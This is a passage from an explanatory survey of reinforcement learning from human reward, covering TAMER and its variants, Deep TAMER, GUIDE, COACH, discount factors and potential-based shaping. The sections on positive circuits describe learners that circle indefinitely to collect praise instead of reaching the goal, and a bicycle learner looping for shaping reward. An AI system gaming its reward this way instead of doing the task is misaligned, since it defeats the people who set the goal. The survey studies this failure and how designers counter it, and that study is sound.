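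Knox and Stone compared the TAMER cars with two SARSA learners, one tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER cars consistently beat the first learner. They also beat the second for the first five attempts, after which the two performed equally well. Cars taught by the five best trainers beat both learners throughout, while cars taught by the five worst did somewhat worse than the learner tuned for 20 attempts. The four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

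These comparisons count games and attempts, which suits tasks where failures must be kept few. They leave out both the trainers' practice and the work of tuning SARSA, which took at least fifty rounds of adjustment. The trainers were also better prepared than the people who trained Sophie or Cobot. Those who received the Mountain Car instructions by email first drove the car themselves until they knew what a nearly perfect run looked like. So the results show that people can teach a task quickly if they know it well and have learned how to give feedback. Knox and Stone concluded that well-tuned autonomous learners outperformed TAMER if they had enough attempts.

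### Adding the task's own reward

If people are good at the start of training and autonomous learners are good at the end, it makes sense to combine them. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) tested eight ways to do this, under the name TAMER+RL. Knox and Stone described human reward as rich in information but flawed. They considered environmental reward flawless because it defines success, though it carries little information.

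Knox and Stone used two models from the Mountain Car trainers, one from a typical session and the best of the 19, to help a SARSA learner through 500 attempts. The trainers gave no further feedback during the experiment. Knox and Stone counted a combination as a success if it beat both the unaided SARSA learner and the original TAMER model, either in total reward or in performance over the last 100 attempts.

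| Method | How the learner uses the predicted human reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adds it to the environmental reward, with a weight that fades | Worked |
| 2 | Treats it as an extra feature when estimating Q-values | Worse than SARSA alone |
| 3 | Copies it into the Q-values at the start | Small, inconsistent gain |
| 4 | Adds it to the Q-values throughout, with a constant weight | Worked |
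| 5 | Gains an extra action, "do what TAMER would do" | Helped with the best model, did harm with the typical one |
| 6 | Adds it to the Q-values only when choosing an action, with a weight that fades | Worked best |
| 7 | Lets TAMER choose the action, with a probability that fades | Worked |
| 8 | Receives a bonus for moving to states with higher predicted human reward | Little effect |

In method 6 the learner chooses the action with the highest value of

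Q(s, a) + weight × Ĥ(s, a)

and multiplies the weight by 0.98 after each attempt. The weight falls to 13% of its original value after 100 attempts and to almost nothing after 500. Early on, the learner therefore drives much as the trainer would like, but it updates its Q-values from the environmental reward alone. If the trainer had a bad habit, such as reversing too late, the learner can eventually drop it.

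The influence of three of the four successful methods faded like this. Most of the failed methods changed how Q-values were estimated, a process Knox and Stone had tuned for SARSA alone. Another problem with Method 2 was that each adjustment to the extra feature's weight changed the estimates for all states and actions at once. Method 8 kept only the highest predicted reward in each state, discarding the comparison between actions. Its failure suggests that the trainers' feedback contained information about which action to choose in a given state, but little about which states were good to be in.

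The starting Q-values also mattered. Mountain Car subtracts 1 point for every step, so if all Q-values start at 0, experience can only lower them. If the trainer's model leads the learner to accelerate right and the estimate for that action falls to −5, the other two actions, still at 0, look better simply because the learner has not tried them. Knox and Stone therefore also tried starting values of about −120, roughly the total reward for a decent run. Trying a good action could then raise its estimate and make the learner more likely to choose it again. SARSA alone did better starting from 0, but almost every combination did better starting from −120.

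Most of the combinations that finished ahead of SARSA were still ahead when Knox and Stone gave SARSA 1,000 attempts instead of 500, so they did more than speed up early learning. With the best trainer's model, however, only methods 6 and 7 collected more total reward than the unchanged TAMER model. The study covers one task and two trainers' models, and it reports each method at its best setting, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere.

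### Training a physical robot

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, a 2013 study, extended TAMER from on-screen tasks to Nexi, a humanoid robot on wheels. The trainer carried a presentation remote with one button for +1 and another for −1. Other buttons paused the learning or stopped the robot. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still, and it chose based on the distance and direction of an object that the trainer could move.

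The program predicted the reward for an action by averaging the feedback from earlier occasions when the robot had taken the same action with the object in a similar position. It averaged the closest examples, using the square root of the number available, rounded down, so after 30 examples of turning left it used the closest five. Averaging limited the effect of a single mistaken press. The program also pulled its predictions towards zero for positions far from any example. Otherwise, one or two early punishments could have made the robot avoid an action wherever the object was.

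By changing only the feedback and the movements of the object, the trainer taught five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the object and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Stop about 2 feet away, as in conversation | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Turn away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Turn from side to side unless the object is in front | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Move as if the object repelled the robot's back | 7.3 | 16.4 |

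Knox himself was the trainer, so these times are weak evidence of how an ordinary owner would do. The study describes Nexi as the first robot to learn purely from free-form human reward, but this seems to overlook Nico, which learned to wave from spoken feedback in 2007.

Its most useful findings come from the unsuccessful sessions, nearly all of which went wrong because the trainer was mistaken about what the robot perceived or was doing. Infrared cameras around the room tracked the object, and when it left their range, the program kept using its last known position. For example, the program might still place the object on the robot's left after the trainer has moved it to the right. If the robot then turns left and the trainer punishes it, the program learns that turning left is bad when the object is on the left, which is the opposite of what the trainer wanted to teach.

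The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. After that, the trainer taught the other four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. By then he had also gained half a day's experience and found a better strategy, so his success was only partly due to the alarm.

Timing caused a second misunderstanding. Nexi took a moment to speed up after changing direction, so the program could register a new action before the trainer could see it. The researchers made each turn last 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds, long enough for the trainer to see what he was judging. Neither problem usually appears in simulations, because the trainer sees on screen the same state that the program uses.

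Giving the trainer a better view of the room would not have helped. The study compares its case with work by Crick and colleagues in which people drove a robot by remote control. The robot learned more from the examples of people who saw only what it could sense than from those of people who saw full video, even though the first group drove worse.

### Deep TAMER

All these learners relied on a few well-chosen numbers, such as the distance to an object. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had the program learn from the raw images of an Atari bowling game. Its input was two consecutive images of 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers, so they replaced the weighted sum with a neural network.

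A large network normally needs far more examples than a person can supply. The researchers reduced the number needed in two ways. First, before anyone gave feedback, they trained part of the network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They then kept this part unchanged, so the trainer's feedback only had to teach a small network to use the 100 numbers. Second, the program stored all the feedback and repeatedly learned from it. In 100 time steps, it typically made four updates in response to new feedback and ten more using stored feedback.

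Warnell and colleagues changed the treatment of credit as well. The original TAMER compares the trainer's reward with a weighted average of its predictions for recent actions. With credits of 0.25 and 0.75, predictions of 0.4 and 1.2 give 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1, so after a reward of 1 the program sees no error, even though both predictions are off. Deep TAMER minimises a separate error for each action:

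credit × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

It therefore pulls both predictions towards 1, the second three times as strongly as the first if they are equally far off.

Nine people each played two games of bowling, practised giving feedback for ten minutes, and then trained an untrained agent for 15 minutes. They gave separate positive and negative signals, not spoken praise. On average, the agents overtook their trainers' scores after seven minutes. By the end, all nine agents had at least matched their trainers, and six had beaten them. The agents' average score also passed that of a professional games tester. The best-known deep reinforcement learning methods of the time reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training.

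Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same images, and their players learned nothing useful. Warnell and colleagues blamed its weighted sum, which is too simple for raw images. That explanation is plausible, but the two programs also differed in how they used stored feedback and measured errors.

The experiment also cast doubt on an assumption Knox and Stone had made in TAMER, that a trainer foresees the effect of an action and responds almost at once. In bowling, trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. A gamma curve like the one in the table above gives about 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. Deep TAMER's standard setting spread credit evenly from 0.2 to 4 seconds, so just over half went to actions two to four seconds old. The even spread worked better in a comparison with eight or nine trainers in each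 group. But at 20 decisions a second, that window covers 76 decisions, and the program has to find the throw among them.

### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) addressed the delay by changing how people give feedback. Earlier systems asked the trainer to click or type a positive or negative response occasionally. In GUIDE, the trainer hovers the mouse pointer over a window, and its position gives a value between −1 and 1 at every step. Because the signal is continuous, the program can shift the whole feedback record back by a fixed amount instead of dividing the credit for each press. The researchers chose two seconds for bowling and one second for the other tasks, after trying it out on themselves.

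The program adds the two kinds of reward at each step:

reward = human reward + environmental reward

DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning method, then learns from the sum with a discount factor of 0.99, so GUIDE is no longer myopic. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classes TAMER and Deep TAMER as reward replacement because predicted human reward replaces the task's reward. GUIDE is closer to Sophie's Kitchen and method 1 of TAMER+RL, and it has the same risks. For example, two of its tasks subtract 1 point per step to encourage speed, and a trainer who holds the pointer at full approval exactly cancels that penalty.

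TAMER's idea of predicting the trainer's feedback is used here for a different purpose. While the person gives feedback, a second network learns to imitate it, and when she stops, the network supplies the human reward in her place.

Fifty people with no prior experience of the tasks or algorithms each gave ten minutes of feedback per task, and training then continued for another ten minutes without them. They trained a program to play a modified bowling game, find treasure in a maze that it could see only in part, and catch an opponent in hide-and-seek. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the other two tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG without human feedback, and GUIDE reached DDPG's level in half the time. It also beat a version of Deep TAMER that Zhang and colleagues had adapted to continuous movement, by up to 40 percentage points on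 average across all 50 trainers.

Comparing GUIDE with DDPG is more informative than comparing it with Deep TAMER, because the feedback is the main difference between GUIDE and DDPG. Deep TAMER received clicks instead of a continuous signal, had no access to the environmental reward and ignored the future, so its lower score doesn't show that hovering is better than clicking. DDPG with a reward hand-designed by experts, free of noise and delay, served as an upper limit. GUIDE came closest to that limit with the trainers who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. People with quicker reflexes also tended to train better hide-and-seek players. Zhang and colleagues thought these trainers' feedback matched the action more closely, and a fixed delay of one second will suit some people better than others.

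### Real-time feedback in 2025 and 2026

GUIDE's imitation of the trainer has to predict the exact value she would give, which is difficult if her standards shift. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the recordings of the 50 trainers and found many cases where nearly identical behaviour received very different values at different times. They suspected that people reward a program for trying at first and later expect results, though lapses of attention could produce the same pattern.

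Their remedy is to compare only what happened within the same five seconds. Suppose that a trainer gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still early in the session, and 0.1 and −0.4 for the same two things later. Judged by the raw values, standing still early on was better than exploring later. Within each short period, exploring wins both times. Each period contains ten recorded values and so yields 45 comparisons, and the program counts a pair as a tie if the values differ by less than 5% of the full range. It then fits a reward r to the comparisons with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

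probability that the trainer prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

For example, if A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the trainer should prefer A 73% of the time.

With the 15 trainers who had the best cognitive scores, programs that continued learning from these comparisons did better than GUIDE in all three tasks. With all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure hunt, because inattentive trainers' feedback produces poor comparisons. Ji and Chen then had the 50 trainers' models vote on each comparison. This gave the best results, beating the expert-designed reward in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, but it required feedback from 50 people, totaling more than eight hours for each of those two tasks. The method changes nothing while the person is present, and Ji and Chen tested it only on old recordings of feedback. No one has yet tried it with new trainers.

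Designers still handle delay in feedback by trial and error. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) adds feedback to a program that learns by imitating examples, and compares three time windows for assigning credit. In one navigation task, the success rate was 69% with a window of 300 milliseconds, 71% with 600 and 76% with 1,000. The results varied so much between the five repetitions that these differences may be due to chance.

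Another approach is to train the people who give the rewards. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), people set each reward with a slider, and a practice program shows them the ideal reward next to their own. The exercises get harder as people improve. The designers must already know the right reward for the practice task, and they hope the skill carries over to tasks for which they don't.

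Designers also have to decide whether the person or the system initiates feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a virtual-reality experiment on working with a robot, in which 23 people gave feedback whenever they chose and 21 gave it when the system asked, all using two buttons. The researchers excluded from the analysis another four people who completed the experiment without giving any feedback, from whom a TAMER robot would have learned nothing.

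## Why can maximising future praise defeat the task?

TAMER ignores every reward after the immediate one. Later rewards can matter, as in the two-door corridor, where the robot needed a high discount factor to choose the door that led to the strong charger. But when the reward comes from a human, a learner that adds up future rewards may collect the most reward by never finishing its task.

### A loop worth more than the goal

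Suppose a robot is standing next to its goal. If it steps onto the goal, the trainer gives it a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. If it walks in a small circle instead, she mildly approves of each step, and it earns 0.1 per step for as long as it keeps going. With a discount factor of γ, circling for ever is worth

0.1 + 0.1γ + 0.1γ² + … = 0.1 / (1 − γ)

At a discount factor of 0.99, circling is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, ten times the reward for finishing, so the robot avoids the goal. At 0.8, circling is worth 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the robot finishes. At 0.9, circling and finishing are both worth 1.

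Knox and Stone (2012) named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. A *positive circuit* is a loop of behaviour that collects more reward than punishment each time round. The trainer could try to make reaching the goal worth more than looping by giving a larger reward there, but at a discount factor of 0.99 that reward would have to be more than 10. At a discount factor of 1, no reward would be large enough, because the loop's total reward grows without limit.

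A trainer can create a loop that a robot can repeat to collect reward, even if she never praises a wrong move. Suppose she gives +1 for each step towards the goal and −0.5 for each step away from it. A robot that steps forward and back again gains 0.5 every time. To prevent this, she would have to make each reprimand at least as large as the praise it cancels.

People tend to do the reverse. The trainers in Sophie's Kitchen gave more praise than punishment from the start. Knox and Stone found the same bias in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER with key presses, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than criticism even though their agents could not clear ten lines a game.

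Earlier designers had mostly avoided the problem by discounting future reward heavily, apparently without noticing the pattern. Programs that learn from environmental reward rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. Cobot used 0.7, Sophie used 0.75, and the robot that learned from scored words used 0.9. One system for training a prosthesis used 0.99, but it took a step every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13% of its value (0.99²⁰⁰). *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015) reports that Knox and Stone obtained some of these figures, which were unpublished, by writing to the researchers.

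### Testing the discount factor

Knox and Stone first reused the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, turning each trainer's feedback into a fixed model of human reward. A SARSA learner then practised on each model for 4,000 attempts at each of 15 discount factors. They stopped any attempt that lasted 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, the learners eventually ran out of time on every attempt with all 19 models, and at 0.99 they did so with 18.

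The learners often drove well at first, but their performance later collapsed. Knox and Stone watched five of them at a discount factor of 1, and each kept repeating roughly the same circuit. With every model, the learner collected more predicted human reward at a discount factor of 1 than at 0, although it drove far worse.

These trainers had originally taught a myopic learner, and may have adapted their feedback to it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which people gave live feedback to learners with different discount factors. They taught a simulated robot, Kermitbot, to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 moves, and the robot moved every 0.8 seconds. The trainers, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, pressed one key for reward and another for punishment. Before the real session, they steered the robot to the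 water themselves and practised training it.

The robot predicted human reward as TAMER does, but it also had a map of the maze and used it to plan. For every square s, the program repeatedly calculated

V(s) = maxₐ [Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the square that action a leads to, and V(s) is the value of the best plan starting from s. Suppose the trainer has praised only the final move into the water, with a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The square next to the water then has a value of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The program calculates these values without moving the robot, whereas a Q-learner would need several trips. This standard planning method is called value iteration, and Knox and Stone later named its combination with TAMER VI-TAMER.

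The program updated all 30 squares about 40 times per move, so the robot almost always followed the best plan for the feedback it had received so far. If it failed to reach the water, slow learning was unlikely to be the reason.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned each trainer to one of five discount factors. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

| Discount factor | Trainers | Robots that reached the water five times |
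|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 7 | 1 to 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 |

(The paper shows the success rates only in a chart. The counts here reproduce its significance tests, except at 0.99, where the range follows from its statement that success fell steadily as the discount factor rose.)

The groups were small, but the differences between discount factors of 0 and 0.9 and between 0 and 1 were statistically significant. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the water had received a more positive balance of feedback than the others. If trainers had simply been reacting to results, the failing robots should have received more criticism. The pattern fits the idea that praise was trapping the robots.

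Trainers adapted to some extent. With a discount factor of 0, they all gave more praise than criticism, but at 0.99 and 1 most gave more criticism. One trainer in the 0.9 group said that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked.

Adapting rarely removed the loops. The models of human reward contained a positive circuit for 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who had mostly criticised. The other seven trainers had all given less than 63 points of praise for every 100 points of criticism, and none had trained a myopic robot. So the feedback that taught all ten myopic robots to reach the water would have kept a robot with a discount factor of 1 away from it.

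### Why continuing tasks helped

One way to remove positive circuits is to make every reward negative, so that the robot does best by finishing quickly. Knox and Stone rejected this because an attempt can also end in failure. If falling into a pit near the start ends the attempt, a robot that loses points with every move will head for the pit.

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) instead changed how the program treated the goal. The first version of the maze was an episodic task, in which each attempt was separate and the robot expected no further reward after reaching the water. The new version was a continuing task, in which the program treated the water as a passage back to the start. When planning its route, the robot now included the rewards it could earn on the next trip.

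In the earlier example, suppose a complete trip takes ten steps, of which nine earn 0.1 each and the last earns 1. The robot is again standing next to the goal, with a discount factor of 0.99. Circling is still worth 10. If the robot steps onto the goal and keeps making trips, it earns the same 0.1 per step plus an extra 0.9 now and on every tenth step afterwards:

10 + 0.9 / (1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 19.4

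Finishing is now the better choice. More generally, if a friendly trainer adds the same amount c to every reward in a continuing task, the total for every policy rises by c / (1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, the extra praise favours policies that take longer to finish. Even in a continuing task, though, the robot will still choose a loop with positive total reward if it earns enough more per step than the complete trip.

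Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment as a continuing task with 107 trainers. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. The success rates at 0 and 0.7 were similar to those at 0.9 and 0.99. Knox and Stone had expected a discount factor of 1 to do worse, because in a task that never ends, many policies have infinite total reward and cannot be compared by it.

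The episodic and continuing experiments took place at different times, so their trainers may have differed. Knox and Stone made a fairer comparison in a later experiment by randomly assigning people to the episodic or continuing version of a maze with both water and a pit. At a discount factor of 0.99, the continuing version was far more successful (p < 0.0001). Knox and Stone described VI-TAMER in the continuing maze as the first successful case of a learner giving substantial weight to future human reward.

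### What the robots had learned

In the continuing maze, myopic and far-sighted robots reached the water about equally often during training. Knox and Stone then tested the successful robots in new situations, first by starting each one from ten different squares off the best route. Of the 19 robots that had trained successfully with a discount factor of 0.99, 18 found the water from all ten squares. Robots with lower discount factors found it less often.

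The second test blocked the usual route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 found a way round, as did one of 14 at 0.9 and one of 12 at 1. No robot with a discount factor below 0.9 did. A robot that has learned to value the water can plan a detour, whereas knowing only which moves earn praise gives it no guidance once those moves are impossible.

The evidence for this explanation is limited, because robots with different discount factors may also have explored different parts of the maze during training. More than half of the robots failed the second test even with a discount factor of 0.99. Looking ahead also helps only if the feedback contains information about the goal. Some trainers said they rewarded moves they would have made themselves, and this feedback indicates a route but not the reason for taking it.

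### The trouble with larger tasks

The maze had only 30 squares, so the program could update every square many times a second. In a larger task, a learner usually has to concentrate on states close to its current one. Knox and Stone tested this with a version of the planner that considered sequences of up to 40 moves from the robot's current position. In the continuing maze at 0.99, the robot took a median of 250 moves to reach the water for the first time with this version, compared with 70 with the original planner.

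They suspected that the trainers' positive bias was again responsible. All values start at 0, and praise raises the values of the squares around the robot. If a nearby square rises to 2 while the squares by the water remain at 0, the robot will stay where it is. The trainer cannot praise the last few moves until the robot gets close enough to make them. Starting with high values everywhere would encourage exploration, but the robot would spend a long time ignoring its trainer's feedback.

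A weaker planner can do better if its objective is wrong. In the episodic maze with the pit, the robots that planned locally succeeded more often than those that planned thoroughly (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone thought the local planners were probably worse at finding the positive circuits.

The results were similar with the Mountain Car models. Making the task continuing improved performance at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and saved 153 steps per attempt at 0.99. But the learner, which also favoured nearby states, still drove best at a discount factor of 0.7 and very poorly above 0.9.

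### Should the learner look ahead?

A myopic learner cannot fall into this trap, and it is easier to build because it only has to predict the next piece of feedback. But it makes more work for the trainer, who has to micromanage the robot, as *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) acknowledges.

A learner that looks ahead can work backwards from a single reward at the goal and improve on the trainer's solution. Suppose she knows only a 25-move route through the maze and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the water. With a discount factor of 0.99, her route is worth 0.99²⁴, or 0.79, and the 19-move route is worth 0.99¹⁸, or 0.83, so the robot will choose the shorter route if it can find it. If she instead praises each move of her route, a myopic robot will follow the longer route.

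Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about what a trainer means by praise. If her praise for each step already includes the value of reaching the water, as TAMER assumes, a learner that adds up that praise over the whole route will count that value again at every step. If she praises only the arrival, a myopic learner misses most of the information in her praise.

Knox and Stone recommended that learners that might have to reach a goal either be myopic or treat the task as continuing. They favoured myopic learning for practical use at the time, because nobody had solved the problem of local planning, but they expected the greatest future advances to come from looking ahead. GUIDE later looked ahead successfully, but it also learned from environmental reward, and the step penalties in two of its tasks make loops less rewarding.

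### Adding reward without changing the best policy

A program can create positive circuits too. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop that collected the reward repeatedly. This is a risk whenever a designer adds rewards to those of the task, including the trainer's rewards in Sophie's Kitchen.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards safely. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

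F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential is rather like height on a hill, with the learner earning points for climbing and paying them back on the way down. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 1 on a square far from the goal, 2 on a square next to it and 0 at the goal itself. The extra rewards are then:

| Move | Extra reward |
|---|---|
| Far square to near square | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
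| Near square back to far square | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Near square to goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 |

A robot that starts on the far square and goes straight to the goal collects 0.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1. If it steps back and forth for ever, each round trip is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.19, and the discounted total is −0.19 / (1 − 0.81) = −1. Both totals equal minus the potential of the starting square, so the environmental reward alone determines which policy is best. The extra rewards can still speed up learning, because they give the robot a useful signal after its first step. They have the same effect as giving the learner better starting estimates.

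Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only form of added reward guaranteed not to change the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the particular task. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to added rewards that did not take this form.

Raw human reward also breaks the rule for potential-based rewards. With a discount factor of 1, such rewards add up to zero around any loop, but 35 of the 42 maze trainers gave feedback that added up to a positive total around at least one loop. The rule also requires the same reward every time the robot moves between the same two states, and the people who talked to the robot dinosaur, for example, did not give this.

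Even a trainer who followed the rule perfectly could not teach a far-sighted robot with these rewards alone. In the example, going to the goal and stepping back and forth both total −1, so without an environmental reward the totals favour neither. Potential-based shaping preserves the best behaviour under a task's own reward, so it still needs that reward to define the task.

A designer could calculate the potential from predicted human reward, but a similar bonus had little effect in TAMER+RL. The most successful TAMER+RL method did not include predicted praise in its Q-values, so repeating a loop of praised actions could not raise them.

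## Does praise judge the action or the learner's progress?

A trainer says "Good dog!" when a dog that is learning to sit lowers its hindquarters halfway and stands up again. A week later, when the dog can sit properly, she ignores the same half-sit because she now expects more.

TAMER and the Q-learners in earlier sections assume that an action in a given state deserves a fixed amount of praise. Suppose that a robot dog predicts its trainer's feedback as TAMER does, with a step size of 0.5, and that its predictions have reached 0.75 for a half-sit and 0.875 for a full sit. Full sits no longer surprise the trainer, so she only murmurs her approval, which counts as 0.3. The prediction for a full sit drops to

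0.875 + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.875) = 0.5875

and the robot goes back to half-sits. If she ignores these, TAMER makes no update, so the robot continues with them until she reprimands it. A Q-learner that scores silence as 0 would lower its estimate for the half-sit, but it would do the same to the full sit once she stopped praising that too.

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a model of feedback as *policy-independent* if it assumes that feedback depends only on the quality of the action. *Policy-dependent* feedback also changes with the learner's current skill, so the same action in the same state can receive different feedback as that skill changes.

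### Praise as a measure of improvement

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) proposed that human feedback resembles the advantage, which is an action's Q-value minus the average Q-value under the learner's current policy. Suppose the dog can walk off, half-sit or sit, and these actions have fixed Q-values of 0, 4 and 10.

| Stage | Walks off / half-sits / sits | Average value | Advantage of half-sit | Advantage of full sit |
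|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% / 10% / 0% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Improving | 10% / 80% / 10% | 4.2 | −0.2 | 5.8 |
| Trained | 0% / 10% / 90% | 9.4 | −5.4 | 0.6 |

A trainer whose feedback matched the advantage would praise the half-sit at first but later reprimand it rather than just stay silent, and her praise for the full sit would fade as the dog mastered it. MacGlashan and colleagues made the same argument with three unnamed actions, and noted that behaviour analysts teach trainers to give feedback this way. Fading praise saves effort, and the trainer never has to declare that training is over.

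### How COACH learns

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is a learning method built on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic program, the actor holds the policy and the critic estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic. Her feedback changes the policy directly, and the program doesn't predict her feedback or Q-values.

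The policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ. After the learner takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, the program makes this update:

change in θ = learning rate × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of the action, and the gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ in that direction, a reprimand moves it in the opposite direction, and silence leaves it unchanged. Common actions get more updates because they happen more often, and dividing by the probability compensates for this.

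Suppose that each of the dog's three actions has a preference, θ, that starts at 0. A standard formula, the softmax, turns preferences into probabilities:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / sum of e^θ over all actions

Each action therefore starts with a probability of 1/3. For this kind of policy, the gradient divided by the probability is 1 − π for the action taken and −π for each of the others. With a learning rate of 0.5, praise of +1 for a half-sit raises its preference by 0.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33 and lowers the other two by 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.17. The probability of a half-sit rises to 45%, and those of the other actions fall to 27% each.

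Later, when the dog sits fully 90% of the time, the murmur worth 0.3 raises the preference for a full sit by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. This change is tiny but in the right direction, unlike TAMER's. Praise for full sits also lowers the preference for half-sits, so they become rarer even if the trainer ignores them.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that such updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback equals the Q-value minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. The advantage meets this condition. But a trainer can't see the learner's policy, so she has to estimate it by watching the learner.

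To let feedback reach earlier actions, COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a running record of recent gradients that fades at a rate λ:

new trace = λ × old trace + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The program then multiplies the feedback by the whole trace instead of just the latest gradient. With λ = 0.9, an action ten steps back gets about 35% as much credit as the latest one. For fast-moving robots, the program also enters each action into the trace slightly late, to allow for the trainer's reaction time.

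### Does a dog's past change the feedback it gets?

Cobot's users gave less feedback as it learned, but trainers may give less praise because they are tired. In an experiment that rules out this explanation, MacGlashan and colleagues asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. After every step, the trainers set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (treats), with 0 labelled "do nothing" and other points labelled for scolding and praise.

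The researchers programmed each dog's three attempts in advance. On the third, every dog avoided the green squares but took a detour. The dogs differed only in their first two attempts. The researchers had told people beforehand whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third attempt.

| First two attempts | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
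|---|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had improved thus tended to praise the same step that the others tended to criticize. The paper doesn't state how many people took part, but the difference between the improving dogs and each of the other two groups was statistically significant.

The advantage matched the feedback less well when the dog had not improved. A dog that keeps taking the detour is performing as usual, so its advantage should be about zero, and a dog that abandons the best route should get the worst feedback. Instead, the dogs that repeated the detour got the lowest average feedback, although the difference between them and the dogs that abandoned the best route was not significant. Their trainers may have been annoyed that the dog had ignored two rounds of criticism.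 They also knew of a faster route, so they may have judged the dog against that route as well as against its own record.

### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER in a simulation without human trainers. The learner had to cross an 8-by-5 grid to a goal while avoiding six squares along the direct route. The researchers ran each combination of learner and feedback 99 times.

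| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task points: +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden square | Did best | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct move | Failed because of positive circuits | Did slightly better than COACH | Did well |
| The advantage under the learner's current policy | Floundered for most of the time; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved in 100 attempts | Did best |

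Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for. COACH was the most adaptable, though it needed a trace to learn from task points. In the last row, a formula supplied exactly the feedback that COACH's convergence proof requires, which no person could do. The test also used a simplified version of TAMER. According to the rule printed in the paper, this version added up the feedback for each action, whereas Knox and Stone's program corrects a prediction. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what happens when a learner misinterprets its feedback than of how the methods would perform with real trainers.

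### Training a robot with a game controller

The physical test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the researchers, gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 by pressing buttons on a Nintendo Wii controller.

With COACH, a robot learned five behaviours in less than two minutes each, including the time to check them. Three were simple responses to a pink ball, such as following it, or approaching it when it was far away and backing off when it was near. The trainer taught the other two in stages. To make the robot go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, they trained it on each object separately and then put both out. To teach it to approach the cylinder, they taught it to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it there, and then pressed the +4 button.

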